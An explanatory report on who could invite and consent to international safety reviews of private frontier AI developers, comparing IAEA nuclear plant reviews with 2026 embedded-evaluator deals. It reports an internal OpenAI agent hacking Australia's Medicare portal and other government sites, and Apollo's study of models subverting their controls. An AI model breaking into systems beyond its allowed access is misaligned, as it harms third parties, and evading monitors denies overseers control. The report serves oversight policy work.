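# Who invites, and who must consent to, international safety reviews of private frontier AI developers

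## What a safety review is and whose permission it needs

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of the day. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic are two American examples. In a safety review, outsiders examine how such a company manages risk, looking at its practices, records and staff as well as its product. The review is international when the reviewers come from several countries.

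Since the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has sent teams of foreign experts to review nuclear power plants, but only when the host state asks. Frontier AI has no settled equivalent. A review of a developer would need a sponsor, the body that organises it, chooses or approves the reviewers and receives their report. It would also need an invitation, the formal request that starts the review, and the consent of every party that could otherwise stop the work or withhold what the reviewers want to see. The sponsor would need leverage, such as the power to grant or withhold market access or a licence, so that refusing a review has consequences. Because the leading developers are private companies that work across borders, it is unclear who could provide any of these.

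### Test, audit, inspection and peer review

Writers on AI often use "test", "audit", "inspection" and "review" as if they were interchangeable. They are different activities, and they need different permissions.

In a model test, outsiders give a model tasks and record what it does. They can do much of this through the same kind of interface that customers use to send requests. Deeper tests need either a version of the model without its safeguards or the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. Government bodies known as safety institutes run such tests before a model's release. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) credit the British and American institutes with finding safety problems that developers then fixed.

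However, tests of a company's public product reveal nothing about models it uses only internally, which may include its most dangerous one. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing conclusions about a whole organisation from one component. They argue that risk comes from the way software, computing hardware and governance interact.

The paper proposes audits as the remedy. An auditor examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to assure other people that the claims are true or that the organisation meets a standard. Part of this work is verification, which means confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. According to the paper, what auditors need from a frontier developer includes model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff.

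The proposed audits would judge a developer partly against its own safety policy, so a developer with a lax policy could pass that part easily. Several of the paper's authors also work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from demand for audits. The paper does acknowledge the method's limits. Of its four levels of assurance, only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. The paper places today's best practice at the lowest level and describes the top two as not yet feasible.

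A regulatory inspection differs from an audit mainly in its legal force. The inspector acts for a state, under a statute that specifies what the company must open to inspection or hand over. The company's consent hardly matters within that state's borders, but the inspector may have no special right of entry elsewhere.

Peer review is the gentlest of the four. Practitioners from the same field visit an organisation, compare its work with good practice elsewhere and recommend improvements. The IAEA sends Operational Safety Review Teams (OSART) to nuclear plants and describes these missions as "neither a regulatory inspection nor audit against national codes and standards". The reviewers read procedures, interview staff, watch people at work and study the plant's operating history. Like auditors, they measure what they find against written standards, in this case the agency's safety standards,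 but their purpose is different. An auditor's opinion allows outsiders to rely on a company's claims, whereas a peer team's recommendations are chiefly for the people who run the plant. The host plant also has a large say in the scope. This makes the visit easier to accept, but it could also let the plant steer reviewers away from a weak spot.

| Activity | What outsiders try to establish | What they need to see at an AI developer |
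|---|---|---|
| Model test | What a model can do, and how it behaves under pressure | The model through an interface; for deeper tests, a version without safeguards, or the weights |
| Audit | Whether the company's claims are true and its practices meet a standard | Training records, governance records, incident logs and staff; the weights where a claim concerns them |
| Regulatory inspection | Whether the company obeys the law | Whatever the statute allows the inspector to demand |
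| Peer review | How well the organisation manages safety, and what it could do better | Staff at work, procedures, incident logs and candid interviews; the weights matter least |

The activities can overlap in one visit. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a developer for weeks or months, might both test models and interview engineers. It still helps to consider each activity separately when asking about consent, because a company that is happy to let foreigners query its model may not want to show them its incident logs.

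### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows why a government other than the developer's own might want to see those logs. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time (18 June in the United States), OpenAI was using an internal agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, to research public medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance programme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

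OpenAI later said that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the model had reached patient records.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later conceded that the direct damage was minor, but the delay angered him more. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, and it used an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The Australian government was responsible for some of the delay. The agency's staff took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and another week passed before the news reached the prime minister's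 office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Albanese disclosed the breach two weeks after the email, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

A parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman declined to appear and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who opened with an apology. Kwon said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI confirmed its agents had accessed data within at least five Australian federal and state government websites. The company had notified more than 100 organisations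 worldwide of incidents in which its agents acted against their users' intentions. Kwon also agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

Australia knew only what OpenAI had chosen to look for and report. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same hearing that his company had searched and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. That assurance also depends on a company's search of its own records.

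Pre-release testing, in which outsiders test a model before the public gets it, would probably not have helped, because the model was not a public product and the breach happened while OpenAI was evaluating it. The evidence was in the logs of those runs. The reasons for a month of silence were in internal correspondence and staff recollections, which an auditor or a peer reviewer would ask for but a model tester would not.

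The government's response was partial. On 24 September it published the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review. The review covered, among other things, what AI firms should have to disclose and how they should cooperate during an incident. On 10 November the government accepted all of the review's recommendations. According to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, companies will have to report misbehaving models immediately and open their models for evaluation. A planned regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that refuse independent checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and the country's AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments.

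This would give model testing legal backing. The announcement did not settle whether the new powers will also reach a company's logs and staff in California. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, questioned where the government would find people able to do the testing.

As well as affecting Australia, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki, and the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from the company. Fortune (2026) noted that no American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, although the European Union's AI Act may have. If an AI agent enters a state's systems, the state may therefore learn of it because the developer chooses to disclose it or because another jurisdiction's law requires disclosure.

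### Why a reactor has a host and a developer does not

If the problem had been a foreign nuclear plant, Australia would at least have known which government to approach. A plant stands on one site, operates under one country's licence and answers to one national regulator. The leader of an IAEA mission meets the plant's managers and the other organisations involved in the host country to settle the scope. The utility and the regulator can comment on the report before the agency finalises it. All these parties are under the authority of the host government, which can speak for the whole plant. The reviewers also have to visit the plant, since much of their work is watching operators do their jobs.

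A frontier developer does not operate in a single place. It may have its headquarters in one country, train models in data centres in two or three others, employ researchers in several more and sell nearly everywhere. Its home government is that of the country where it is based, and it must obey that government's law first. But the home government does not control data centres on another state's soil. Australian security agencies have urged their government to let companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train models in Australia, so that the country can gain "access and influence" over leading systems, as Information Age reported from the October hearing. Those agencies evidently believe that hosting the computers gives a state some influence over the company.

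Reviewers can also examine much of the evidence remotely. A tester can query a model from any continent, and staff can answer questions by video link, as Anthropic's witnesses did in Sydney. Incident logs can be searched remotely too, though they are sometimes very large. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data for past incidents. Its own models were doing much of the reading on some 7,000 dedicated processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Reviewers could direct such a search from anywhere, but they would depend on the company for both the logs and the computing power.

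Secrecy, however, is a reason to hold part of a review on site. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company might show its most sensitive material only on its own premises, to some members of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. A developer that fears the theft of its weights has good reason to insist on this. Reviewers may therefore still need visas, desks and a locked room, but mainly because the company wants the work done on its premises.

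### Whose consent a review may need

Suppose that a team of experts from four countries wants to spend two weeks inside a US developer. The developer trains its models partly in a data centre abroad, where it rents machines from a cloud company. The team asks to query the newest models, including unreleased ones, to read training records and a year of incident logs, and to interview the staff who decide whether a model is safe to release. At least five kinds of party could get in the way:

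- The company holds the models and the records, and it employs the staff. If it refuses, the team has only the public product to work with. Even a willing company can shape the result: Brundage and colleagues observe that access today usually runs through one-off contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment.
- The home government, here the United States, decides which foreigners enter the country. It may also restrict what technical information they can receive, or object if the developer does secret work for its armed forces.
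- The state where the data centre stands controls access to the site, and its laws may apply to the records stored there. Staff who work in further countries bring in the employment and privacy law of those countries.
- The cloud provider owns the machines and guards the building, where other customers' data may sit as well. Its contract with the developer may not allow outsiders in. If the team wants only copies of records, the developer can perhaps supply them without asking the provider. A look at the hardware is another matter.
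- The reviewers' own governments have to let them go, at least if the experts are officials or hold security clearances. Each government may also have to accept a confidentiality agreement that stops its expert from reporting back. A government in Australia's position, with a breach of its own systems to investigate, might find that hard to sign.

A refusal by the company would end the visit, but if the cloud provider refused, the team might only have to skip the data centre. The team also could not copy the nuclear rules unchanged. The IAEA bars nationals of the host country from its review teams, and to apply that rule here, someone would first have to decide whether the host is the United States or the country with the data centre.

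## Nuclear plant reviews at the host state's request

A nuclear operator that wants an international review needs consent from fewer parties than an AI developer that rents computers abroad. The operator's government forwards the request, and that government also controls the border, the regulator and the land under the plant. The IAEA has run its OSART missions on this basis since 1982. As sponsor, the Agency picks the reviewers and writes the report. But it has almost no leverage over an operator that declines a review, and people in the host country can limit a mission at nearly every step.

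### From the request to the return visit

Under the IAEA's *OSART Guidelines* (2022), a plant's operator requests a mission through the national nuclear regulator or another government body. The request should reach the Agency's head of nuclear safety and security 18 to 24 months before the proposed visit. It names the plant, a contact person and the dates, and it may propose a scope. According to the IAEA's *Preparing for an OSART mission*, the utility, the plant or the regulator must formally commit early on to paying for the mission, although some countries can draw on the Agency's technical cooperation fund.

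The Agency then appoints a team leader and a deputy from its own staff. Twelve to eighteen months before the mission, they spend three days at the plant to agree on the scope with its managers and explain to the staff how the review works. The review of an operating plant normally covers ten subjects, including leadership, training, maintenance and accident management, though the host can ask for changes to the list. It excludes security, except where a safety measure might weaken security or a security measure might weaken safety.

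Before the visit, the plant compares itself with the IAEA's safety standards and writes down where it falls short. At least a month ahead, it sends the team an advance information package containing this self-assessment, along with its organisation charts, safety indicators and main procedures. The package also covers reportable events, with a short account of the root-cause analyses from the past three years. If the plant has found a gap itself and has a reasonable plan to close it, the team can record a "self-identified issue", which credits the plant for its self-assessment.

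The team has up to 16 outside reviewers, most of whom work at other nuclear plants, and up to three observers from plants that expect to host a mission. Reviewers need at least ten years in the nuclear field and five in a supervisory or managerial post in the area they will review.

The visit lasts about two and a half weeks. Reviewers prioritize watching people at work over reading documents and conducting interviews. Every afternoon, each reviewer goes over the day's facts with a counterpart from the plant. The team then holds its own meeting, where a senior member of the plant's staff, the "host plant peer", can sit in and correct mistakes. This protects the team from misunderstandings, but it also lets the plant hear criticism and start disputing it while the team is still forming its views. Under the code of conduct, reviewers should not back down when a counterpart becomes defensive.

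The team can reach three main kinds of finding:

- A recommendation means that the plant does not adequately meet an IAEA safety standard. It describes what the plant should achieve and leaves the method to the plant.
- A suggestion points out an opportunity for further improvement, which the plant "should consider".
- A good practice is something markedly better than reviewers have seen elsewhere, which other plants could copy.

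The missions do not give a plant an overall mark. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*, they do not try to evaluate a plant's safety performance as a whole.

The team agrees its technical notes with the plant and hands them over before it leaves. The team leader turns the notes into a report, which goes to the state that requested the mission after the operator and the regulator have had a chance to comment. According to the IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?*, the report is at first restricted to the Agency, the utility and the regulator. After 90 days the Agency lifts the restriction unless the host country objects. The Agency publishes good practices immediately, but it adds the problems to its results database only if the report becomes unrestricted.

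A smaller team usually returns for four or five days, 12 to 18 months after the mission. It rates progress on each problem as resolved, satisfactory or insufficient. If too many problems are rated insufficient (for example, more than half, when there are ten or more), the Agency, which cannot send a team uninvited, recommends that the state invite another follow-up a year later.

Operators seem to act on the findings. The IAEA analysed 35 follow-up missions from 2012 to 2018 and found that operators had resolved, or made satisfactory progress on, more than 95% of the issues. The Agency was assessing its own service, "satisfactory progress" includes unfinished work, and the hosts had volunteered. But outsiders went back and checked in each case, which is better evidence than an operator's word.

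### The state's invitation and the operator's cooperation

The team enters the country at the state's request, but the review's usefulness depends mostly on the operator. The operator names a counterpart for each subject and should free that person from other duties throughout the visit. It also arranges access to the site, keeps work on its normal schedule and encourages staff to speak openly. A government could perhaps press an unwilling operator to host a team, but the reviewers would probably learn less.

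Either the government or the plant operator can initiate a review. World Nuclear News' *Bruce B implements OSART recommendations* reports that Canada's nuclear regulator requested a mission to four reactors run by Bruce Power, a private company. Atom Media's *An OSART Mission Begins at Novovoronezh NPP to Assess Operational Safety* quotes the Russian plant as saying "we ourselves initiated this process". An operator that wants a mission normally needs a government body to forward its request. If no government body does so, the operator could still turn to the reviews that nuclear operators run among themselves.

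### A private company's plant in Illinois

Clinton Power Station, a single-reactor plant operated by the private company Exelon Generation, hosted a mission in August 2014 at the US government's request. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, did not conduct the review, but a regional administrator said in the agency's *International Safety Review Team Visits Clinton Nuclear Plant* (2014) that NRC staff would follow the mission closely, partly because of the safety significance of any outcomes. Clinton's managers therefore knew that a serious finding would interest the agency with power over their licence.

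The IAEA assembled a team of 14 from ten countries and its own staff. Exelon did much of the preparation, carrying out a self-assessment and comparing the station with other plants. During the visit, it let the reviewers watch work in progress and examine many of the plant's programmes in depth.

The IAEA reviewers praised Clinton's use of cameras and robots to reduce workers' exposure to radiation, and Exelon's common management model, which let the company compare one plant with another. But they wanted Clinton to deal with its backlog of lower-priority maintenance and complete the plant-specific analysis behind its severe-accident guidelines. They also found that Clinton could miss lessons from abroad because it needed a better way to screen reports from other plants, a gap that foreign reviewers are well placed to spot.

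The report went to Exelon and the US government. Clinton's managers said they were willing to accept a return visit in about 18 months. In April 2016 the NRC publicly released the *Clinton Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) Follow Up Mission Report* (2016).

Private ownership did not prevent the review at Clinton. The reviewers' nationality was not an obstacle at a later American mission either. The 16-member team that visited the Tennessee Valley Authority's Sequoyah plant in 2017 came from 12 countries, including China, according to *International Safety Review Team Visits Sequoyah Nuclear Power Plant* (2017). An American AI developer, or its government, would probably find a Chinese reviewer much harder to accept.

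### Reviewing the headquarters

The IAEA's corporate OSART missions are a closer precedent for reviewing an AI developer than its reviews of single plants, because the developer's decisions that matter most to safety are often made at head office. The missions, offered since 2013, examine the central functions of a company that operates nuclear plants. Under the IAEA's *Corporate OSART Guidelines* (2022), reviewers look at how senior managers set policy and priorities, how the company oversees itself, how it handles hiring and purchasing, and what support its plants get in an emergency.

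Companies divide safety activities differently between headquarters and plants, so the team leader has to establish who does what before the mission. If headquarters carries out an activity, or supervises a contractor that does, the corporate review covers it. Work that a plant does for itself normally belongs in a plant review. If nobody carries out an activity, the leader records a gap and raises it with the company.

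A team could use the same method at OpenAI, asking who approved running an agent without the usual safeguards, who was watching when it entered the Medicare portal, and who decided when to tell Australia. If nobody was responsible for one of those jobs, that would also be a finding.

Corporate reviewers are senior people, such as plant managers, heads of corporate oversight and recently retired executives. They start at headquarters, spend part of the first week at one or more plants, and then return. At the plants, they ask managers and staff about the support they get from headquarters. The team leader also meets the company's chief nuclear officer daily for much of the mission.

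The IAEA carried out such a review at the French utility EDF in 2014. A follow-up team spent four days there two years later, according to Flux Energie's *IAEA review team*. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA mission says EDF needs further safety improvements* reports that the team found EDF had addressed every suggestion but still needed to improve its training and its analysis of events.

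The corporate mission has a large gap as a model for AI because it covers neither the design of nuclear plants nor security. Much of an AI developer's work is design, since its staff choose the training data, train the model and build its safeguards. A review that excluded security would largely ignore the protection of model weights against theft. Both subjects could be added for AI, but they are the ones on which a developer has most to keep secret.

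### The attempt to make reviews compulsory

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, which made voluntary review look inadequate. That June, the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, proposed that the Agency review one in ten of the world's reactors, chosen at random, over three years. He argued that operators would take more care if any plant might be picked. The world had about 440 reactors, so his plan implied roughly 15 reviews a year. Several years later, the Agency was still conducting six to eight missions a year.

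Member states did not accept the proposal. In September 2011 they adopted an action plan that asked every country with nuclear power plants to "voluntarily" host at least one OSART mission within three years, starting with older plants, and regular missions after that. Germany and Switzerland were among the countries that had wanted a stronger plan, while the United States, China and India were among those that opposed compulsory checks.

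The opponents regarded nuclear safety as a national responsibility and did not want outsiders overruling their regulators. The IAEA's statute also supported their position, since it allows the agency to apply its safety standards to a state's own nuclear activities at that state's request. Making reviews mandatory would have required a new commitment from states, and several with large nuclear programmes were unwilling to make it.

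The Convention on Nuclear Safety, an existing treaty, might have been a suitable place for such a duty. Its members must already report on their own safety and answer one another's questions. But amending the treaty proved difficult even on other subjects. In 2015, a Swiss proposal to add stricter reactor design requirements failed to win consensus, and members instead adopted the Vienna Declaration, a non-binding statement of principles.

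A formal duty would not have guaranteed participation either. According to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026), 13 of the 98 members submitted no national report for the April 2026 meeting, and 11 did not attend. None of the 13 runs a nuclear power plant, so this matters less. Participating members exchanged thousands of written questions, and their reports were meant to cover what they had done about the findings of international review missions. That puts some pressure on a state that has hosted a mission to act on the findings, but it does not oblige any state to invite one.

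States still differ in how often they invite missions. Clinton's was the 177th OSART mission. At six to eight a year, the total should now be well above 200. But only eight of the first 177 went to the United States, which had about 100 reactors, nearly a quarter of the world's. India had run power reactors since 1969 but did not host a mission until 2012. When the IAEA published its analysis of follow-up visits, it was still urging states that had not recently hosted a mission to do so.

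A state that invites reviewers can still choose a convenient subject and date. The IAEA has a separate service that reviews national regulators. In the NRC paper, the staff recommended hosting such a mission on radioactive materials and asked for approval to begin arranging the invitation with the State Department. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records that the commissioners agreed that November to a mission exclusively on materials, which left out power reactors, and told the staff to wait three years before requesting it.

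### Zaporizhzhya: an invitation from a state without control

These arrangements assume that the state entitled to invite the reviewers can also let them in. In March 2022, Russian forces seized Europe's largest nuclear plant, Zaporizhzhya in southern Ukraine, though employees of the Ukrainian operator, Energoatom, kept running it. Ukraine still had the right to invite the IAEA, but Russian forces now controlled access to the site.

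The IAEA spent months trying to arrange a visit. In June, Energoatom objected because it feared that a mission would lend legitimacy to the occupation. By August, shells were hitting the site and both governments said they wanted the IAEA there, but disagreed about the route. A team arriving through Russian-held territory might have appeared to accept Russia as the host. Russia eventually agreed to a route through Ukrainian-held territory. Director General Rafael Grossi and his team crossed the front line on 1 September 2022, inspected the damage and left some experts at the plant.

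This was an emergency mission to support the plant and check its nuclear material, not an OSART, and it took place without the usual year or more of preparation. It went ahead because Ukraine agreed to the visit and Russia agreed to let the team in. The Agency had no power to enforce its advice. Grossi called for a protection zone around the plant, but the Russian troops stayed, and IAEA staff stationed there later reported that they could not enter some areas.

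The disagreement over who is responsible for the Zaporizhzhya plant has continued. At the convention's meeting in April 2026, one member said it could only partly meet its safety obligations because it had lost control of a nuclear installation in an armed conflict. Other members recorded their disagreement with the reporting on Zaporizhzhya.

An AI developer could face a milder version of the same problem in peacetime if its home government approved a review but the country hosting its data centre did not. Both governments might also see the invitation as a claim to authority over the company and argue about who should issue it.

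### Why anyone invites reviewers, and whether an AI company would

Operators keep asking for OSART missions partly because they are useful. A plant gets more than two weeks of advice from people who run similar plants, and it can send its own staff on missions elsewhere to learn how the reviews work. An AI developer could also learn from how others investigate incidents or decide that a model is safe to release. But reviewers would be hard to find, because many of the people who know this work best are employed by competitors. This is much less of a concern for a nuclear plant in Illinois hosting an engineer from Slovakia. Requiring at least ten years in the field would also exclude a large share of the AI experts who don't work for competitors.

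The reviewers would also need standards to measure the company against. Every OSART recommendation has to refer to an IAEA safety standard, but governments have not agreed on anything as detailed for frontier AI. The reviewers might have little more to use than the company's own safety policy.

Reputation is another reason to invite a team. The host can hold a press conference on the last day of the mission, and the Russian plant expressed enthusiasm in a press release. Nuclear operators also suffer from each other's accidents. After Fukushima, Germany decided to close all its reactors. The AI break-ins of 2026 give developers a similar motive to reassure governments. OpenAI's claim that its agent did not reach patient records would be more convincing if an outside team had examined the logs.

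Government pressure would be harder to reproduce for AI developers. A nuclear operator needs a licence from its regulator, and states question one another about safety under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. American AI developers need no comparable operating licence, and no treaty makes governments answer for them in the same way.

The most appealing feature for an AI company may be the low risk to the host. The host can influence the scope and comment on the draft, its government can keep the report private, and ignoring the advice carries no penalty. A company confident in its records might well accept a review on those terms, but one with something serious to hide would not ask for it. Some treaties let inspectors enter without a new invitation, but only because governments agreed to this in advance.

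The terms would also offer little to a country that had been harmed, because an OSART report goes to the state that requested the mission. If the United States invited a team to OpenAI on the same basis, it would receive the findings about the Medicare breach. Australia would have a right to see them only if the United States allowed the report to be published.

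## Reviewers invited by the company: Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI invited outside reviewers into their offices. Each company gave the main consent and did much of a sponsor's job by choosing the reviewers and negotiating what they could see and publish. These arrangements avoid the biggest obstacle to a review, which is the developer's refusal. But the reviewers have little leverage, because a company that dislikes one organisation's conditions can invite another.

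### From pledge to agreement

In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI had let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in all. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

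On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and committed his company to embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same day that his company would follow. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman said evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. Ten days later, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that the principles give the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

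On 29 September both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as the other signatories.

It was harder to agree on what reviewers could publish. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over this for fear of losing trade secrets, but Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, set out the company's arrangements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

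### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Third-tier evaluators also get access close to an employee's, and so far METR is the only one. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has had early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

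Six METR staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the models' internal architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, after an internal check. The team works apart from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see what it is doing.

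Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may publicly describe those redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, without revealing the redacted content. This gives METR a little leverage, since a company that redacted too much would risk a public complaint from the reviewers it had invited.

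Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, though it admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, so the bank cannot choose or remove its examiner.

### What Apollo agreed with OpenAI

Apollo Research studies whether AI models work covertly against the people who train them. Its agreement with OpenAI illustrates how much a company can control without a veto. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will look for "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment or the controls on it, or those of its successors.

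The team will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their controls.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models, including unreleased ones and snapshots saved during training. It will also provide relevant training data, test results, records of behaviour that its monitors flagged, and the computing power for Apollo's own experiments. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that this access covers only the agreed claims and specific models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not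 to withhold information merely because the information might look bad.

OpenAI also selects the employees who may talk to the team, though Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches the reviewers, the reviewers must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further rule on how Apollo can use what employees tell it. Apollo cannot publish information based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

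Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week during a training run. Apollo would ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI confirmed the gap, Apollo could publish it, and the public would have the company's confirmation as well as the engineer's recollection. If OpenAI declined, Apollo would need to find the gap in the logs. If those logs fell outside the agreed models or dates, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had refused to attest to something, and it is unclear how much Apollo could reveal about what that was.

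The rule is understandable, because employees can be wrong and reviewers who publish a misunderstanding will damage their own credibility. But the company has the least reason to attest to an engineer's account when it contradicts the company's own, which is also when the account is most valuable.

Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and the other on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions and which questions it could not assess. Readers might therefore learn that Apollo found a serious problem but be unable to check the evidence.

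### The agreements side by side

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a shorter and narrower assignment. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, on the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour in its models.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
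| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Length | No fixed term reported | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access to staff | Much like a colleague's, with three excluded subjects | Employees selected by OpenAI | Not among the access Transluce lists |
| Payment | METR accepts none | Not reported | None; OpenAI covers computing costs |
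| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | No company veto | Two reports; employees' remarks need attestation or independent proof | Nothing about models used only internally |

The company chose the evaluator in every case. OpenAI also must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

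The two companies' reviewers also differ in their access to internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the US broadcaster NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. At Anthropic, METR has the same tools as the company's risk assessors, which presumably include some internal messaging.

METR is funded by donations and doesn't charge for its evaluations. But according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, AI companies have given it access to their models and free usage, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. METR might find that hard to replace if its relationship with a developer broke down. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company.

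METR also plans two assessments at OpenAI. In the first, it will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model gets rewards for completing tasks. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the access OpenAI agrees to. There is only a preliminary agreement for the second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring systems.

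Goodfire's role looks the least like a review. Goodfire will study how models work internally to help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

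Transluce's terms do not specify who can end the pilot early. In practice OpenAI probably could, since the reviewers work on its premises and use its devices and computing power. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns directly with the committee, which will receive the unredacted findings. The committee is a useful way to reach people above the managers under review, although it is still part of OpenAI.

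### The evaluators' own conditions

The terms look weaker than what evaluators had asked for in September. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, sets out five conditions. It has more than 100 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Many other signatories work for organisations that would gain from embedded evaluation, including METR, SecureBio and Transluce.

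Evaluators should first of all be independent, meaning that no AI company owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or makes payment depend on their findings. Transluce seems to meet this condition, since it takes no payment and has editorial control. It is less clear that Goodfire does. The letter contains no objection to companies choosing their own evaluators, although this gives a company influence before the work begins.

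A company should also use several organisations with different expertise. OpenAI does this better than Anthropic, which has given its deepest access only to METR.

The letter's transparency condition would allow only temporary redactions that protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Anthropic's predefined categories come fairly close to this standard. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove "other non-public information", which could cover almost anything a reviewer sees on site. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is even more restrictive. OpenAI does meet another part of the condition, direct communication with a board-level body.

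The fourth condition is protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. Transluce's published terms contain no such protection. The letter has no similar condition protecting employees who talk to evaluators.

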